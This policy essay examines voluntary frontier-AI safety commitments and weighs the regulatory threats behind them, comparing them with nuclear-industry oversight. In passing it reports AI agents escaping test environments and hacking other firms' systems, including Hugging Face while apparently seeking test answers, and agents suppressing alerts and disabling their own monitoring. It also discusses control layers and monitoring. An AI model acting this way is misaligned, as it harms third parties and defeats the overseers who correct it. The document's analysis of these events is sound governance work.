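Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build them have promised governments that they will test the models for dangers and guard them against theft. The companies have mostly judged their own progress, as chemical companies did in the early years of Responsible Care. Outsiders have had to work out from published documents whether the companies kept these promises.

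### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, which is called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments covered rewards for people who find flaws, ways to identify AI-made images and sound, public reports on each model's abilities and limits, and research on social problems.

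The first seven companies made these promises only for models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. Companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

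In May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

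The promise to stop is stronger on paper than anything in the 2023 commitments. But each company set its own limit and judged whether its own models had crossed it, as if each utility wrote its own version of INPO's performance objectives and graded its own plant.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed before the Seoul summit. Most frameworks set thresholds in advance for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. The company tests a new model for these abilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the weights.

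Companies also often let outside specialists test their models. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant this access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. California's SB 53, which Ziosi examines in *Trust but Verify* (2026), turns some of the companies' promises into legal duties.

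In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's own safety standards in internal testing, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a finished product without a regulator's order. OpenAI's motive is less clear, because it confirmed the decision on September 28, the day before its president signed a new safety agreement at the White House, when it had a strong incentive to look careful.

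### The joint promises of late 2026

That month the heads of the leading companies had also called for slower development. On September 12 the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Any of the companies could have slowed down alone. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that competition had driven much of the progress, so the executives' proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

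On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
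2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

The clause about hacking clearly came from incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

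The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

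In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broader principles for responsible development. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had brought the parties together. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

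| Commitment | Who made it | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | No one in particular | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Mainly the companies | No penalty |
| Safety frameworks | Each company for itself | The company, sometimes with invited testers | The company decides |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No enforcement announced |

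The accord is the only one of the four that calls for an outside audit of every signatory. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the accord does not appear to require companies to share the results with one another. Peer pressure at INPO depends on that sharing. Outside audits under Responsible Care also had no detectable effect on accidents.

### Scoring the companies against their promises

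Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive assessment of whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each question on which it had published enough evidence, and zero otherwise.

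The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13 percent, or four points. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company had a perfect score. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent, 11 companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

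These numbers measure what companies disclose, which may differ a lot from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with excellent security might describe none of it, to avoid helping thieves, and would get the same zero as a company with no security. Some of the signers also developed few models and had little to protect. Nor can the study show whether the promises changed anything, because a company could score well for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it and what they changed.

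A later assessment, the December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, covers a wider range of conduct. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, and outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass human abilities. The experts graded general safety practice, so a low mark does not mean that a company broke a promise. Both assessments also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, whereas INPO bases its grades on weeks of watching people work. However, nobody outside the industry can see those grades.

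### Promises that companies narrowed, delayed or dropped

In 2025, two companies were late to publish safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before it published a safety report on it. Google said the first release was experimental. A group of British MPs later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not release one until August. It appears to have given no public reason for the delay.

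OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed a model's power to persuade people from the list of dangers the framework tracks, and planned to address persuasion through its rules for users instead. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another company released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the overall danger had changed, and would announce it publicly.

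Anthropic retreated furthest from its promises. It originally committed to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise and more public reporting on risks. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be no safer. It also said that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

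The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone loses money and perhaps its influence over everyone else. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. This is the free-rider problem that the economic models of voluntary agreements describe, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their policies to allow for it. INPO's founders had an easier task because most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a utility that spent more on training did not lose customers to a careless one.

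A company can also fail to carry out promises it has left in place. During a 2026 safety test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without the proper security checks. An INPO-style team might have learned this by interviewing staff, but a published framework could not have revealed it.

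### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest counterpart to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it supports outside research. Like INPO, which began partly as a way to share lessons, it also lets members tell one another about weaknesses and threats.

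But the Forum does not grade its members or send teams into their laboratories. It appears never to have expelled anyone, and expulsion would do a company little harm, because companies don't need to be members to release models. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, and would lose the evidence it usually relies on to show that its training complies with regulations.

The Forum's six members took the top six places in the study by Wang and colleagues, each scoring at least 60 percent, but this does not show that membership made them more careful. They are among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports than a small company has, and all six signed in the first round. Two of the 30 questions also concern participation in an information-sharing forum, so membership itself probably earned them points. Studies of Responsible Care had the same difficulty isolating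 the effect of membership.

### Lessons from nuclear power and aviation

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford paper, Simpson, Ortega and Trager examine how industry groups improved safety in aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, and use them to make five recommendations for industry groups such as the Forum and two for national regulators. They think voluntary programs can play an important part in governing AI because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They also think such programs need not burden companies excessively.

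However, both industries have powerful regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for American airlines and the NRC for utilities. Their histories can show that voluntary programs work well alongside a regulator, but not how such programs would do without one, and frontier AI companies are closer to having no regulator.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many are about weapons, including the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, and treaties and bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation and is the most relevant to INPO.

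Writers in this last group want companies to prevent harm before it happens, as nuclear operators must. One proposal, which Hatz credits to Wasil and colleagues, would make developers show that a model's risks stay below a limit set in advance. Others recommend a single government body to audit companies or respond to incidents, with private auditors doing part of the work. Ortega suggests that developers decide beforehand which events they will report. Several works examine the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints. Hatz does not mention INPO in the summary, so these writers seem to have paid much more attention to the NRC than to the industry's private oversight body.

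Critics object that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the comparison to help. AI is software with uses across the economy, and an inspector cannot find it with a radiation detector. It changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. It can supply concepts, make an ambitious idea easier to discuss, or show what would fail, such as an inspection method that works for reactors but would not work for software.

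This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. Hatz also selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so writers who expected to find some are probably overrepresented among the 43. Some of the critics' points matter less for INPO than for weapons treaties. INPO's evaluators watch how people work and how managers respond to problems, and they could do much of that at a software company. The speed of change would be a bigger problem, because a team that visits every two years would miss several generations of models.

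### A private standards body for AI

The main proposals of 2026 are modeled on Wall Street, and none appears to name INPO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

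Companies would submit models to the proposed body up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, including deception and help with cyberattacks. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. That would give the body control over market access, which INPO has never had.

Nguyen and colleagues think a body of this kind could work, but they see several problems with the design. Companies would pay for their own evaluation, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. INPO's members also pay for their own evaluators, though their interdependence gives them a stronger interest in honest results. The researchers also warn that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is. Because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date, they advise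 certifying a company's processes and monitoring them continuously, which would be closer to INPO's approach.

The plan that followed is weaker than Hassabis's. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the three companies want to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

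It would write standards for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. This would answer one of Wang and colleagues' main complaints, that the promises are worded too vaguely to check. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that the founders could use the standards to keep competitors out.

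A body that certifies auditors would resemble the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO. To copy INPO, the three companies would have to let one another's engineers into their laboratories and compare grades in front of their chief executives. Utilities could lend staff to evaluate one another's plants without giving away much a competitor could use, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent evaluators, and companies would still need a reason to let them in.

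## What regulatory threat stands behind the AI commitments

A utility that disagrees with INPO still needs an NRC license to run its reactor, but an AI company needs no license to train a model, or to release one in the United States. Governments can punish AI companies after a model is trained or released, and breaking some promises that began as voluntary now carries legal penalties. How much a company should fear those penalties depends on the four conditions of credibility: legal power, political will, the capacity to act in time, and knowledge of the breach.

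### The European Commission

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI models than any American authority. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

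These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

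A company can meet its duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by satisfying the code's three chapters another way. Similarly, a utility can meet the NRC's training rule by keeping its INPO accreditation or by proving compliance some other way.

The Commission has started to use its powers. Mätzler, who represents some of the companies involved, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It does not appear to have fined a developer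 or removed a model from the market yet.

It is uncertain whether the Commission is willing to go further. It has warned OpenAI and others that bans could follow if they do not get their models under control, according to Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026). But several nonprofits and researchers were worried enough to write to EU leaders, asking them to follow up the questions with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary, as summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). They also point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

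The Commission's greatest weakness is its lack of information about what AI companies are doing. In July 2026, according to KQED, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

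### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

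*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an approach in which companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. Under this approach, the law does not limit how capable a model may be.

In one respect SB 53 goes further than federal law does for INPO, because the NRC cannot fine a utility just for ignoring an INPO finding. But each AI company decides what to promise. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that finds a promise too expensive can write a weaker framework and follow that, so the law does more to punish careless violations than to stop companies from weakening their promises.

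California's political will has changed quickly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Industry lobbying also weakened its replacement, SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face hack it asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, state legislators introduced two much tougher bills.

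The hack also showed how little the state is entitled to know. SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which The New Republic describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Employees could tell the state some of what companies don't have to report, but late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protections, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains.

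The state will also need people who can judge what companies send it. Singer and colleagues recommend strengthening California's network of evaluators and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Governments and companies compete for such people. By the time the report appeared, one contributor had joined California's emergency services office, another Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

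### Other states and Washington

New York's RAISE Act also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, based on the other two. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, because many companies will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

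The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG (2026) warns that some of those laws may not survive, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026.

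Uncertainty over federal law still weakens the states' threat. A company deciding whether to spend money on compliance must consider the chance that the law will disappear, as Lyon and Maxwell's companies had to consider the chance that a bill would fail. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's finding that divided principals have less control also applies, since the states want binding rules and the White House has preferred voluntary ones. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the accord that Trump and the companies signed in September.

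The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can already act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a published safety promise could count as deception. Duball cites reports that the FTC was widening an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and impose penalties if the company violates that order.

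Congress may add to these powers. On September 24, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so the senators would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. AI and data centers influenced voters in the election, according to surveys that Uuk cites.

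This makes the industry-wide threat more credible than it was in 2025, but Trump can still veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law would also need an agency to write and enforce its rules. In 1983, Congress gave the NRC twelve months to act on the training of nuclear plant workers, but a binding rule took ten years. An AI company may release several generations of models in one year.

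### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can act now, under laws that predate these models. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint accuses the company of ignoring warnings and releasing a product that endangers children, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The suit also names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. If such claims succeed, executives could bear some of the cost themselves, which Millstone's managers largely avoided. Eight more states sued on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported.

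Those suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users. The Hugging Face hack led to separate investigations that bear more directly on safety testing. In early August, 15 attorneys general asked, but did not order, OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the kind of tests that led to the hack until it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

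The week before the subpoena, OpenAI said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the company as preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI may therefore have been as worried about investors as about the attorneys general.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every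 major AI laboratory had identified.

Bonta also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared its conversion to a for-profit business. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement requires, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. It is one of the few safety commitments by an AI company that a named official can enforce, but it applies only to OpenAI.

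The attorneys general have legal power and, in both parties, the will to use it, but they have more difficulty learning what happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. The NRC would not normally need a lawsuit to see a utility's records, because its inspectors work at the plant.

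### Can a voluntary standard become a legal one?

Someone harmed by an AI system could also sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force in such cases, because an American court can use them to judge what reasonable care required. Avijit Ghosh, a contributor to the paper, works at Hugging Face, though the paper appeared a year before the hack.

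A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

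B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so a court applying the formula would expect the company to run the test.

A published framework makes a negligence case easier to win because it shows that the company knew about the danger and considered the test worthwhile. Such a case would need a claim like Bonta's that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), though his own suit relies on other laws.

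But negligence law is a weak substitute for a regulator. A victim must prove that the skipped test caused the harm, which may be impossible if nobody knows what the test would have found. A company that skips tests without causing an accident pays nothing. Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to publish vaguer promises, which would give courts less to hold them to. And a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

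The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with that last problem for nuclear power by capping what the industry must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap if a federal body certifies their safety practices. The cap would give developers a reason to seek inspection, but the public would bear any loss above it.

### Penalties compared with revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). That is roughly $137 million a day. The table shows how long OpenAI would take to earn the maximum fines. For comparison, it includes the NRC's maximum fine on the 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier example, which earns about $860,000 a day.

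| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | About half an hour |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | Under 3 minutes of each day |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million if higher | About 11 days |
| NRC | $372,240 per violation per day | About 10 hours of each day |

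Only the European fine is large enough to affect a decision on its own. The Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover, so for a company growing this fast the maximum would be less than 11 days of current revenue. That could still exceed the fine the NRC proposed for Davis-Besse's owner, which equaled six days of revenue.

The American fines would matter more to a smaller company, since one with annual revenue of $500 million would need about 18 hours to earn $1 million. Violations can also add up, and a public finding of lawbreaking could frighten customers and investors. But the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too small on their own to deter the largest developers. The NRC's fines have the same weakness, but the NRC can also keep a reactor from running.

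### Who can stop a model?

The European Commission's power comes closest to the NRC's power over reactors, because it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The company could still train that model in the United States and sell it everywhere else. It might also decide to do without European customers for a while, whereas a utility with one plant cannot do without that plant. If the developer has already published the model's weights, no government can recall every copy.

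No American authority licenses AI models. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but the state must first prove its case. With a reactor, the burden of proof is usually on the utility, which must satisfy the NRC before starting or restarting it.

One of the California bills of December 7, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would change this. It would make large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, and let independent evaluators check the figures. The governor's emergency services office could limit the computing power used to build more capable systems. It could also delay a company's own use of models that automate AI research, after making formal findings and considering milder steps. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI's models broke into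 Hugging Face during testing, which a ban on sales would not have prevented. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Bonta as a sponsor.

None of the laws in force puts government inspectors inside AI companies the way the NRC stations them at every nuclear plant. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the other California bill, the Assure Act, would place independent auditors there and extend state rules to more companies. An auditor who works in the building every day could notice a rushed test, like those before the Hugging Face hack. The auditors' effectiveness would depend largely on who chooses and pays them, and on whether employees can talk to them freely.

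OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with two organizations reviewing its response to the hack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They may have broken the rules, but the firings could still make other employees less willing to speak to an auditor.

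Even an inspector with full access might miss problems that the company itself has not noticed. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face intrusion until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant also went unnoticed, but reactors do not disable their own monitoring, as these agents could.

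### If a company skips a promised test

A company could promise in its framework to check every new model for signs that it could escape human control, then skip the check to release a model on time. A dispute over OpenAI comes close to this. In May 2026 the company published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assign each new model to one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

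OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project points out, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have made the missing assessments privately and only failed to publish them.

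Outsiders spotted the gap because the framework called for a rating and the reports did not contain one. Their complaint became public in September, after all three releases. If a company had published a rating without running the test behind it, outsiders would have seen no gap. The omission would have come out only if an employee spoke up or an official asked for the test records. The Commission can demand those records, but it would need a reason to suspect an omission.

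California could act under SB 53, but it appears to have announced no penalty over the missing tiers. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a test lets a company release a model two weeks earlier and earn an extra $100 million. A $3 million fine would not deter the company even if it were sure to pay. A European fine of $1.5 billion, which is 3 percent of $50 billion in annual revenue, would deter it if it put the chance of paying above about 7 percent. Europe has imposed no such fine so far, so a company can only guess at that chance.

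The Hugging Face case shows how long enforcement can take even when a breach is public. OpenAI disclosed the hack on July 21, and California sued 118 days later, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 within a week of hearing that operators were asleep.

| | AI company skips a promised test | Nuclear plant ignores an INPO finding |
|---|---|---|
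| Who may find out | Employees, invited auditors, or readers who notice a gap in a published report | INPO on its next visit, and the resident inspector who reads the evaluation |
| Who can act | California's attorney general; the Commission, if the model is sold in Europe | INPO and the insurer; the NRC, if the fault breaks federal rules |
| How soon | Probably months, and often after release | Within days in an emergency, but sometimes only after years of decline |
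| Possible cost | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3 percent of turnover in Europe | Higher premiums; about $860,000 a day in lost revenue if the reactor stops |

An AI company sometimes faces a stronger regulatory threat than a nuclear plant does. A company that breaks its own published framework has broken California law, while the NRC may do nothing about an INPO finding that lies outside federal rules. But other institutions are already watching the plant. INPO will return, the insurer will see the grade, and an inspector will be on site the next morning. At an AI company, monitoring usually starts only after someone discovers a breach.

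### Would a stronger threat help?

Some researchers think the current laws are about right for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This view gets some support from OpenAI's decisions to slow its development in August 2026 and cancel a release in September, both without an order from any regulator. But attorneys general were demanding answers at the time, and the public was alarmed. In the nuclear industry, such pressure faded between accidents, while inspections continued. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53's approach, also write that the law should not be the last step.

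A more skeptical view is that stronger threats would do harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how federal officials have opposed state laws because they fear that overregulation would slow AI development. Stronger threats could also make companies less candid, a risk INPO's officials cited when they kept evaluations secret. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports about its agents disabling monitoring and its models becoming harder to supervise, so a competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that their company should publish less.

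This objection applies more to lawsuits than to inspection. For years, the NRC was lenient about minor violations that utilities reported themselves, and it could read INPO's evaluations without making them public. An AI regulator could offer companies similar terms. Relying on companies' candor alone is risky, since California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of its incidents even under subpoena.

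Supporters of licensing can argue that competition will weaken any promise a company is free to rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened commitments in case competitors are less careful. SB 53 cannot prevent this, because it enforces whatever framework a company currently has. A licensing requirement would bind every developer in its territory, so a careful company would not lose customers at home to a careless one. It would do less about developers abroad, which may be why Altman called in September for both federal regulation and an agreement with China to slow development.

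Licensing alone would not be enough. The NRC had all its licensing powers, and decades of reactor engineering to draw on, while Millstone declined and Davis-Besse corroded. Without a settled way to measure a model's dangers, an AI licensing body would have trouble setting limits and might refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones. Resident auditors would be useful with or without a license, because they could tell a regulator whether companies had run the tests they promised.
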